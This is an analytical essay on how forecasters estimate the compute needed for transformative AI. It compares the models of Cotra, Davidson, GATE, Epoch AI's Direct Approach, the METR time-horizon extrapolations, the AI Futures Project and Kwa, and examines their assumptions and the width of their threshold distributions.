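In a simple calculation with these investments and no help from AI, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes about eight years. Developers cross one OOM by using a larger share of existing chips and the other three at 0.4 OOMs a year. A more careful calculation with more bottlenecks gives 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortens that to five.

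If AI takes over half the tasks in a research field, the researchers can move to the other half and do twice as much on each task. If AI also does twice as much on each of its tasks, the field's output doubles. AI may do far more than that, but the human tasks then limit total output, which Davidson guesses could rise at most eightfold. When AI performs a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. This factor is between 1.25 and about 2 when AI performs 20% of the tasks, and between 4 and 64 when it performs 75%.

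Equipment also limits output and research, because neither people nor AI can do a machine's work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without any extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce resource is compute for experiments.

Better software, cheaper hardware and a richer economy all enlarge the next training run. The larger run crosses more thresholds, AI takes over more research tasks, and the cycle repeats. Ten years before full automation in the median simulation, hardware and software each double about every three years, together adding roughly 0.2 OOMs a year. One year before, hardware doubles every 0.3 years and software every 0.2 years, together adding about 2.5 OOMs a year.

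As a result, moving the threshold has a smaller effect on the date than it has in Cotra's model. Davidson compared the two for three requirements, with a wider gap for the higher ones:

| Full requirement | Gap | Date of TAI on Cotra's curves | Date of full automation in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

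Six OOMs make a difference of 19 years on Cotra's curves but 12 years in Davidson's model, even though he forecasts the harder target. This is partly because the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation widens too. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI begins to help with research earlier, which also brings full automation forward. The period between 20% and 100% automation lasts longer because it spans more OOMs.

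Developers may also need a smaller training run if they give the trained model more computation per problem, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. OpenAI found that choosing among 100 answers improved results on math problems as much as making the model 30 times larger would. Developers would have computation to spare, because by the time they could afford a 1e36 FLOP training run, they could also run about ten trillion copies of the trained system. Davidson thinks this could lower the training requirement for full automation by one to three OOMs, or possibly more, and bring the date forward by about five years. The reviewer saw a version with this option switched off and wanted it on because developers would almost certainly use it.

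### What the simulations give

Davidson and Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. They drew the full requirement from the adjusted version of Cotra's distribution. For most other inputs, half the draws fell between a conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. Draws with a high requirement also tended to have a wide gap.

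Some combinations of sampled inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. In those cases, Davidson's model kept the requirement for full automation and redrew the other inputs. Cotra had already removed probability from requirements that seemed too low, and Davidson did not want to count the same evidence twice by redrawing the requirement as well. Redrawing the other inputs lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

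The published results are as follows:

| Percentile | AI can readily automate 20% of tasks | AI can readily automate 100% | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2029 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 2030 | 2032 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2038 | 2043 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2058 | 2070 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 2088 | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

Each column ranks the simulations separately, so a row does not describe a single possible future. This is why the two median dates are five years apart even though the median transition takes only 2.9 years. The last column also leaves out the 11% of simulations that don't reach full automation by 2100. Some of those had probably passed 20% and were moving slowly, so the column somewhat understates how long the transition takes.

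For tasks in AI research, the median transition takes 4.3 years. Davidson thinks research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would begin to affect it earlier.

He repeated the analysis with a distribution whose median was about 1e31 FLOP. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median transition shortened to 1.7 years. Changing the median threshold by five OOMs therefore moved the date by about ten years, or two years per OOM. At the 0.36 OOMs a year used in the simplified calculation for Cotra's report, five OOMs would take 14 years.

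His own probabilities for the length of the transition are more spread out than the simulation results. The median is still three years, but he gives a 10% chance that it takes less than about four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years. The model leaves out most of the delays in training and deploying AI. It also leaves out sudden jumps in capability, to which he gives a probability of about 6%.

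### When a harder goal brings an earlier start

A critic who read the model's code found that raising the compute requirement for full automation can lower the early thresholds, because the model places them at multiples of the gap. Suppose a forecaster decides that full automation requires 1e39 FLOP instead of 1e36, because the hardest tasks need far more reinforcement learning, but she still expects language models to reach 20% of tasks at 1e32. She has to widen the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, which also spreads out the thresholds below 20%. The 10% threshold falls from 1.4e31 to 3e30 FLOP and the 5% threshold from 4e30 to 3e29. The wake-up at 6% then requires a full OOM less compute and arrives about two and a half years earlier, even though her view of the easy tasks has not changed.

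In OOMs, the wake-up threshold equals the full requirement minus 1.33 times the gap. It falls whenever the gap grows by more than three quarters of the increase in the full requirement. The wake-up can therefore come earlier even if the forecaster raises the thresholds for both 20% and 100%. This happens, for example, when the full requirement rises from 3e29 to 1e33 FLOP and the gap widens from 2 to 5 OOMs.

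Davidson replied to the critic that if tasks lie close together above 20%, one should expect them, other things equal, to lie closer together below 20% too. That is reasonable as a tendency, but the code makes it an exact rule. The code also doesn't fit his own report, in which he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the central case, the code gives 1.9 OOMs from 1% to 20% and 4 OOMs from 20% to 100%.

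The critic tried tying the early thresholds to the 20% threshold instead. The forecaster's change of mind then did not affect when the wake-up happened, and the transition from 20% to 100% took 11 years rather than 8.6. When this version was adjusted to match the distances Davidson said he expected, full automation came a little over two years earlier. That is small compared with the spread of the simulations, but it matters to anyone using the model to predict when AI will start to attract heavy investment. A separate input for the spacing below 20%, correlated with the gap but not determined by it, would remove the problem.

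The critic also doubted Davidson's broader conclusion that a slower transition means earlier AGI when the full requirement is fixed. This holds in the model if only the gap changes. But whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate may also make human researchers harder to replace and extra computation per problem less useful to models. When the critic changed all three inputs together, the transition became slower and AGI came later.

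Another difficulty is that automation may create new tasks that AI cannot yet do. Davidson suggested counting them in the full requirement. However, the number of new tasks depends on how long the transition takes, which the model is supposed to predict. The threshold would then no longer be a fixed number that a forecaster could estimate in advance.

### GATE

In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) took over Davidson's idea of a gap for a model of how AI affects the whole economy. They start with 10% of tasks already automated, a figure they base partly on how much the world spends on computing. The share stays at 10% until effective compute C reaches a starting level S. It then rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale until C reaches the full requirement T:

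share automated = 10% + 90% × (log C − log S) / (log T − log S).

T defaults to 1e36.5 FLOP (about 3e36), and users can set it anywhere from 1e33 to 1e41. The gap between S and T is 55% of the distance, in OOMs, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to T, although one heading in the paper says 52%. With that run at 5e25 FLOP, the distance is 10.8 OOMs and the gap is 5.9. Automation therefore rises above 10% at about 4e30 FLOP, and each further OOM adds about 15 percentage points.

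The default for T and its range come from Cotra's report. Her figures are in 2020 FLOP, while GATE measures effective compute in 2025 FLOP, and the explanation of the default mentions no conversion. At GATE's starting rate of software progress, five years of better algorithms add more than one OOM of effective compute, so converting the threshold would lower it by more than one OOM. This is small compared with the eight-OOM range, but it would make every predicted date earlier.

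As in Davidson's model, extra computation while a system is running can make up for a smaller training run. By default, two OOMs of running computation replace one OOM of training, up to a limit of five OOMs of running computation, so a system can do a task even if its training run falls 2.5 OOMs short of the task's threshold. Software can improve at most 10,000-fold. Even with running computation and software at these limits, full automation takes a training run of about 1e30 physical FLOP. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips may severely limit training beyond about 1e28 to 1e31 FLOP, but GATE doesn't include this limit.

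GATE differs most from Davidson's model in how investment responds to the threshold. In Davidson's model, investors react once AI can do 6% of tasks. In GATE, an imaginary social planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximise people's welfare over time. In the standard version, this planner knows exactly where the thresholds are, so it invests heavily long before the automation pays off.

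According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. During automation, economic growth in the model rises to between 2 and 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year. Even with conservative assumptions, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But with the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. It recommends using the results only as a qualitative description. Its documentation says that the results are not Epoch AI's forecasts and that surprising ones may come from errors in the optimisation. Epoch AI later noted that the model has more than forty parameters and that its add-ons can make simulations especially unstable.

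One of these add-ons makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go, though not about where T is. The planner considers several automation curves that coincide at first, but only one reaches 100% and the others level off earlier. Whenever automation continues past the point where a curve levels off, the planner discards that curve and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This uncertainty tends to reduce or delay investment.

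Erdil and colleagues left out curves that reach 100% at a different T because the planner would quickly rule them out. The line in GATE is straight and the planner sees exactly how much AI has automated, so the planner can calculate T from two observations on the slope. Real forecasters don't know the shape of the curve, and nobody has a precise measure of the share of tasks that AI can perform.

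## Can measured AI performance locate the threshold better than the brain can?

GATE and Davidson's model both take the requirement for full automation from Cotra's comparisons with the brain. By 2023, developers had trained enough models of different sizes for forecasters to try extrapolating the models' own performance. Epoch AI extrapolated how well language models predict text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, later extrapolated the length of programming tasks models can complete.

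### Text that passes for an expert's

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose scientific papers a judge could not tell from real ones. They reasoned that a model that could write such papers cheaply would probably transform the economy.

The method starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the errors of models of different sizes. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its error is large when it gives a low probability to the token that actually follows. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the average error L roughly follows

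L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that no model can remove, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Their sum is the gap between the model and a perfect predictor.

Suppose an ideal judge has to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text, and knows how likely each was to produce every token. Each token shifts the judge's odds a little, and the gap is roughly the average size of that shift on a natural-logarithm scale. To reach odds of nine to one, which is 2.2 on this scale, the judge needs about 22 tokens if the gap is 0.1, and twice as many if the gap is half that.

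Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, and Epoch AI calls the ratio of the two amounts the slowdown factor. Its staff estimated this factor in an internal poll, with a median of 53 and a 70% range of about 10 to 290. They also estimated how long the model should be able to fool a judge, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

A simplified calculation starts from the middle of the range for length, about 21,000 tokens. If people need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, the ideal judge needs about 400 tokens, and the gap has to shrink to 0.0055. With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, the model that reaches that gap with the least training compute has about 1e15 parameters and is trained on 2e18 tokens, more than a million times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter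 per token, so the total is about 1e34 FLOP. That is close to the middle of Cotra's distribution, although her figures assume 2020 algorithms and these assume 2023 algorithms.

The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. Because α is only 0.34 and β 0.28, shrinking the gap tenfold takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute. The poll's 80% range for the length of the text therefore covers two OOMs of length but 13 OOMs of compute. Adding the uncertainty about human judges gives an 80% range from roughly 1e25 to 1e43 FLOP, even with the scaling law held fixed. The scaling law is also uncertain, and lowering β by 0.05, one standard deviation in Epoch AI's model, raises the central estimate from 1e34 to 1e38 FLOP.

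The Direct Approach used a measured relationship instead of the brain, but its distribution is about as wide as Cotra's. Most of the width comes from the poll. Researchers could narrow some of it by testing how much text people need to recognise a model's writing, but Epoch AI had no reliable data on this.

### An upper bound, then an estimate

Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound on the requirement. A model that imitates an expert has to reproduce everything about the expert's writing, including habits that make no difference to the science. Developers may find a way to automate good reasoning with less compute.

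The bound depends on assumptions that may not hold. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to internet text, and scientific writing may follow a different one. The calculation also extrapolates the law far beyond Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test it. Chinchilla has a gap of about 0.23, some forty times larger than the gap required here. Finally, a model may write a convincing paper about an experiment it could not have carried out. If fooling a reader is easier than doing research, the requirement for transformative AI could lie above the bound.

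Epoch AI needed a central estimate for its forecast, so it moved the whole distribution down. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 1e25 FLOP, in OOMs, by 5/7, so a requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if models of the current type remained dominant, but it did not derive the factor from anything. It also took probability away from levels developers had already tried, up to about 1e25 FLOP. In the simplified calculation, the factor alone lowers the median from 1e34 to about 3e31 and the top of the 80% range from 1e43 to about 6e37.

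Combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the adjusted distribution gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The probability is 57% by 2030 and 91% by 2100. The model starts with a $61 million training run in 2023, which buys about 2e25 FLOP. Reaching 3e31 FLOP by 2029 requires growth of about one OOM a year, nearly three times the rate in the simplified calculation for Cotra's report. The faster trend and the lower threshold both contribute a lot to the early median. Growth slows once spending approaches a cap, which Epoch AI puts between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output, so high requirements take decades to reach. Epoch AI says these dates extrapolate trends and are not its overall view.

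### From the length of a task to effective compute

The AI Futures Project chose a narrower target, the automated coder, and a different measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software and research tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how much human work the model can replace, not how long the model itself runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% success grew at a similar rate but were about five times shorter.

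AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, from April 2025, had already separated the question of what horizon a superhuman coder needs from the question of when models will reach it. The December 2025 version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, adds effective compute as an intermediate step between the horizon and the date. It first simulates how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, which gives an estimate of effective compute for each model whose horizon METR has measured. The forecasters then extend the trend of horizon against effective compute until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. The effective compute at that point is the threshold.

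For example, if effective compute grows by one OOM a year and the horizon doubles every six months, each doubling takes half an OOM. If an automated coder needs a horizon ten doublings longer than today's, its threshold lies 5 OOMs above today's level.

The model uses the horizon only to set the threshold, and one of its developers said that they could have used biological anchors instead. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at the threshold. As in Davidson's model, AI speeds up research before reaching the threshold.

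This method has an advantage over the brain comparison because the tasks resemble the work in question and every new model adds a data point. But the forecasters still had to choose the required horizon and decide whether doublings would get easier. They gave both inputs probability distributions and drew from them in thousands of simulations.

### How long a horizon is enough?

In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median estimate was that an AI would need an 80% time horizon of about 125 years of human work to replace a project's coding staff. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years.

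The argument for such high figures, even though no programming task takes one person 125 years, is that METR's tasks are much tidier than a real job. They come with clear instructions and need little knowledge of an existing codebase, while a company's engineers rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. A model may therefore need an enormous horizon on tidy tasks before it can do untidy ones that take a few weeks. A commenter on the model called both figures complete overkill for automating enough coding that experiments and the choice of research directions become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years, which was partly why he had chosen a lower value. He also wondered whether the right figure might be as low as one month or closer to 100 years.

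Lifland's version of the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. His own median forecast was mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. His 90th percentile was 2085, compared with 2062 in the model. Kokotajlo moved his model's median back by a year to 2030. He gave about a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

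Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles are 58 years apart. In Epoch AI's forecast, which has a broader target, they are 59 years apart. Measuring performance on relevant tasks did not make the forecast narrower, although much of the width in both forecasts comes from the slow growth of compute in later decades.

How the forecasters modelled research also mattered more than the data. With median inputs, the December model's date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the *AI 2027* model's. Two of those years came from giving early AI less influence on research. Another two came from modelling slower growth in compute and staff and treating compute for experiments as a limit. Revised inputs, mostly about the horizon, added only about one year.

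### Does each doubling get easier?

Let n be the number of doublings between today's horizon and the required one. If the first doubling takes e OOMs of effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as much as the one before, the distance to the threshold is

e × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d).

When d is 1, every doubling takes the same amount and the distance is n × e. When d is below 1, the sum never exceeds e/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute. The AI Futures Project calls d the doubling difficulty growth factor.

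The table assumes an 80% horizon of one hour today, a first doubling that takes 5.5 months (the project's median at the time), and steady growth in effective compute. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Each doubling takes 10% less (d = 0.9) | All doublings take the same (d = 1) | Each doubling takes 10% more (d = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 years | 5.0 years | 8.5 years |
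| 3 years | 3.4 years | 5.8 years | 10.6 years |
| 125 years | 3.9 years | 8.2 years | 20.7 years |

The dispute over the required horizon matters a great deal if doublings get harder, but hardly at all if they get easier, because the last doublings would then happen very quickly.

The forecasters favoured a value below 1 because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on coding tasks of any length. Such a system has an infinite horizon in the ordinary sense of the term, which a steady exponential never reaches. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, an exponential trend would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

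A commenter objected that this argument concerns METR's scale and may have little to do with programmers' jobs. If the longest tasks on the scale are close together in difficulty, a system that masters one soon masters the rest, and its horizon rises sharply with little extra effective compute. In the model, an automated coder then needs less effective compute as well, but this is justified only if the same change makes coding easier to automate. The commenter would have lowered the threshold by only part of the difference. One of the modellers replied that a very long horizon would itself be strong evidence of an automated coder. That would be true if the horizon kept its ordinary meaning at such lengths, which is doubtful when the required value may be 125 years.

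The data do not determine the value of d either. Horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before, as they would if doublings were getting easier. But scores on other benchmarks also began rising faster, and there is no reason to expect those to become infinite. Kokotajlo thought a better explanation was that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning. They cannot keep increasing that spending at the same pace once it makes up most of the cost of training, so he expected the trend to slow again.

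In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reported that changing d alone can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, thought the horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine d precisely. The new approach replaced a dispute about how many FLOP the brain's work requires with one about how a benchmark behaves far beyond its longest task, and the second dispute can also shift the date by two decades.

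### A shorter requirement

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasters also adopted a new version of METR's measurements, added recent models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

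The update reports only the combined effect of these changes, but the formula gives a rough estimate of the cut's contribution. Going from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, that saves about six months when all doublings take the same amount of compute, and about two months in the example where each takes 10% less than the one before. Shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves 19 months in the first case and 11 in the second. The faster trend probably accounts for most of the shift in Kokotajlo's median.

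Lowering the requirement is reasonable if a model turns out to be more useful to programmers than its horizon suggested. But Opus 4.6 also did well on METR's tasks, which helped shorten the estimated doubling time. If its horizon was part of what made it impressive, the same evidence entered the forecast twice.

### The end of the ruler

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This limit applies mainly to the 50% horizon. At the usual ratio between the two horizons, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about three hours. From three hours, a requirement of one working year is more than nine doublings away, and a requirement of 125 working years is about sixteen doublings away.

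The measurements were already imprecise below the limit. According to METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The original study had only about 170 tasks, and few were long. Most of the longer tasks had no human completion times, so the researchers estimated them. If their estimates were consistently too high or too low, they would misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

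A further weakness of the 80% horizon, which the AI Futures Model uses, is that it can get shorter when an AI system improves on tasks it usually fails. This can happen because METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, too few to fit easy and hard tasks separately.

These problems matter much less for the average growth rate than for d, which depends on whether the slope is changing. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a 50% error at one end barely changes the slope over that range. But any upturn that precedes an infinite horizon would show up in the newest models, and METR has too few tasks long enough to measure those models well.

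METR can write longer tasks and plans to extend the suite, but each doubling of the horizon makes the tasks more expensive to build and to time. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up by 2027. If it did, forecasters could not tell a steady exponential from a curve about to go vertical.

Even with more tasks, the meaning of a long horizon would be unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last for months require people to work together. A three-year horizon might mean that a system can do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR sees no right answer, because none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. Horizons also depend heavily on the type of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

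### Using the work itself as the measure

Kwa's model does without the horizon. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and predicts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can automate:

f = 1 / (1 + (E½/E)^v).

E is effective compute, E½ is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Physical compute C follows a fixed projection, while software efficiency S grows according to

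S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

L is the number of human researchers. They work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so at 99% automation each of those tasks gets a hundred times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from more labour and more compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Kwa was deliberately cautious. He assumed that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, that extra work on one task cannot make up for a lack of work on another, and that progress does not speed up unless its inputs do. He also left out the skill of choosing good research directions, which in the AI Futures Model can cause a further acceleration after coding is automated.

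He assumed that AI could already automate 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With the formula for f, these guesses imply that the threshold for 99% automation is between 3 and about 10 OOMs above the January 2026 level, with a middle value of about 6. Effective compute initially grows about thirteenfold (1.1 OOMs) a year, and at that pace it would take a little under six years to reach the middle value. The full model gives a median of 2032 (mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another).

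Kwa's range for the threshold is less than half as wide as the Direct Approach's, mainly because he set firm limits on each input and assumed that automation will continue along the same S-shaped curve. If the last tens of percent of research are harder to automate than the curve implies, the threshold could lie far above his range. He chose the inputs by consulting other models and asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project. He could not test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. This evidence is much too weak to support his conclusion that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

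Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on the horizon, including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It kept the horizon as one of three methods but gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Because an uplift of 1 means no speedup, it extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

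The required level matters less for uplift than for the horizon. Raising it from 20 to 40 adds about five months at Kokotajlo's growth rate. But the forecasters don't know the current uplift. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but probably underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a lower bound. An Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave 4. With the other medians unchanged, the automated coder is 44 months away if the current uplift is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4.

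The growth rate comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 1.25 seven months earlier, but that was the median for a group of heavy users, while the later figure was a geometric mean. An earlier METR experiment also found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would distort the level more than the growth rate, but the bias may have grown as enthusiasm for coding agents grew.

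The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and the forecasters guess what annual revenue would correspond to an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company devotes to customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and each method uses the same projections of compute and research. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

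Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast for this update, thought his version of the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Both pairs of figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any delay governments or companies might choose.

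## What justifies the shape and width of a threshold distribution?

Halstead lowered his model's probabilities because they seemed too confident, and Cotra chose her weights by similar judgement. Forecasters have looked for firmer grounds. Some start from ignorance and spread the probability evenly. Others look at how long comparable projects took, combine several rough analogies, or estimate directly what a given amount of compute could do.

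### Spreading the probability evenly

A forecaster who has no reason to favor any of several possibilities may give them equal probability. However, the result depends on whether the scale is FLOP or its exponent, as the earlier comparison showed.

Few people would defend spreading the probability evenly over the number of FLOP, but other scales are harder to dismiss. A forecaster might claim to know nothing about the year in which developers will reach the threshold, or about how accurately a language model must predict text before it can do the job. The table compares the four choices for a threshold between 1e25 and 1e40 FLOP. The year calculation starts with compute at 1e25 FLOP and increases it by 0.7 OOMs a year for four years and by 0.4 OOMs a year after that. The prediction error calculation uses the scaling law from the Direct Approach, in which the removable part of the error shrinks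 tenfold with every 6.5 OOMs of compute.

| Probability spread evenly over | Share of the first OOM (1e25 to 1e26) | Share of the last OOM (1e39 to 1e40) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Almost zero | 90% |
| Exponents | 7% | 7% |
| Years | 4% | 7% |
| Prediction error | 30% | 0.2% |

All four forecasters could say that they know nothing except the range, so ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer the exponents. A better argument for them starts from the assumption in Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) that every doubling of training compute brings the same amount of AI progress. Someone who accepts this has a reason to give every doubling the same probability, at least before looking at what current systems can do. The exponents also have a practical advantage. If compute grows as a fixed power of model size, a log-uniform distribution over one is also log-uniform over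 the other, so forecasters don't have to agree on which to use.

The ends of the range also need justification, because they affect the probability assigned to each OOM. Raising the top from 1e40 to 1e45 FLOP lowers each OOM's share from 6.7% to 5%, and lowering the top to 1e35 raises the share to 10%. Davidson therefore recommends a uniform distribution only when there is a level by which the threshold has very probably been reached. He used evolution's 1e41 FLOP as the top of his own log-uniform distribution. He set the bottom at 1e21 because he reasoned that the first AGI will probably use at least as much computation per second as a brain and that its developers will have to run it for two weeks to find the bugs. He assigned 20% to requirements above 1e41, which left 4% for each of the 20 OOMs in the range.

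Two forecasters who agree on the median and width of a threshold distribution can still disagree about the next few years. Suppose both put the median at 1e33 and 80% of the probability between 1e27 and 1e39, but one uses a log-uniform distribution and the other a log-normal one, which is a bell curve over the exponents. The first forecaster then puts 6.7% of the probability between 1e27 and 1e28, while the second puts 4.3% there. If the largest run to date is near 1e27, the first forecaster considers it about 1.5 times as likely that the next tenfold increase in compute will reach the threshold.

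### Counting each rise in compute as a trial

Davidson's main method does not use an upper end. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI.

He starts from Laplace's rule for a person who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen N times out of N. The rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will rise again. If each year of AI research since 1956 is a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%. But the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

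Davidson therefore estimated the chance of success on the first trial from comparable projects. For example, he listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that serious scientific fields had set out to achieve, and their median time to completion was 75 years. From this and three other comparisons he settled on 1/300 for the first year, with a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

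In the compute version, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Each OOM contains about 231 such trials. If the first trial succeeds with probability 1/N, then with his default settings the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure together shows that the probability of at least one success in n trials is n/(n + N − 1). Every OOM contains the same number of trials, so the result can be written in OOMs:

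F = m / (m + M),

where m is the number of OOMs above the starting point and M is the value of m at which the probability reaches 50%. This is a threshold distribution like the others, and the forecaster has to choose only where to start counting and how large M is.

Davidson chose them in several ways. In one, he converts his yearly figure into compute. Over seven years, better algorithms had made image recognition 44 times as efficient while the total number of researcher-years in AI had roughly doubled, so he took one doubling of research to be worth about five doublings of compute. In two others, he sets even odds at the computation of a human lifetime or of evolution. The table shows the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, and those from his log-uniform distribution.

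| Basis of the distribution | Largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | Largest run costs $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly figure converted into compute | 7% | 13% |
| Even odds at 1e24 FLOP (lifetime), counting from 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| Even odds at 1e41 FLOP (evolution), counting from 1e21 | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 1e21 to 1e41 FLOP | 15% | 28% |

The lifetime version's median is 17 OOMs lower than the evolution version's, but it gives a lower chance of AGI by 2036 because it starts with the compute that one dollar bought in 1956. It therefore includes nearly 18 OOMs of failed trials, while the evolution version includes fewer than three. The starting point affects this result more than the median does. Davidson weighted the four versions and the two spending levels equally, which gives about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

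The upper part of these distributions is hard to believe. In the evolution version, a third of the probability lies above 1e61 FLOP, 20 OOMs more than evolution used. The formula cannot account for an amount of compute that is very probably enough, a limitation Davidson acknowledges. The formula is more useful for the next few OOMs than for the end of the century.

The method still depends on the choice of scale, because someone has to decide what counts as a trial. If each fixed amount of additional FLOP were a trial, the formula would go from 10% to 90% as compute grew 81-fold, so 80% of the probability would lie within two OOMs. Davidson rejected this because he was uncertain even about the order of magnitude. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if they are proportional increases in research effort, and 15% if they are proportional increases in compute.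 The record of past projects gives a rough idea of how fast ambitious research succeeds, but forecasters can't use it to decide whether to measure the effort in years, people or FLOP. The method also leaves out evidence from systems such as GPT-3, so anyone who thinks that the abilities of current systems are the best evidence will want to change the answer considerably.

### What a mixture of analogies contains

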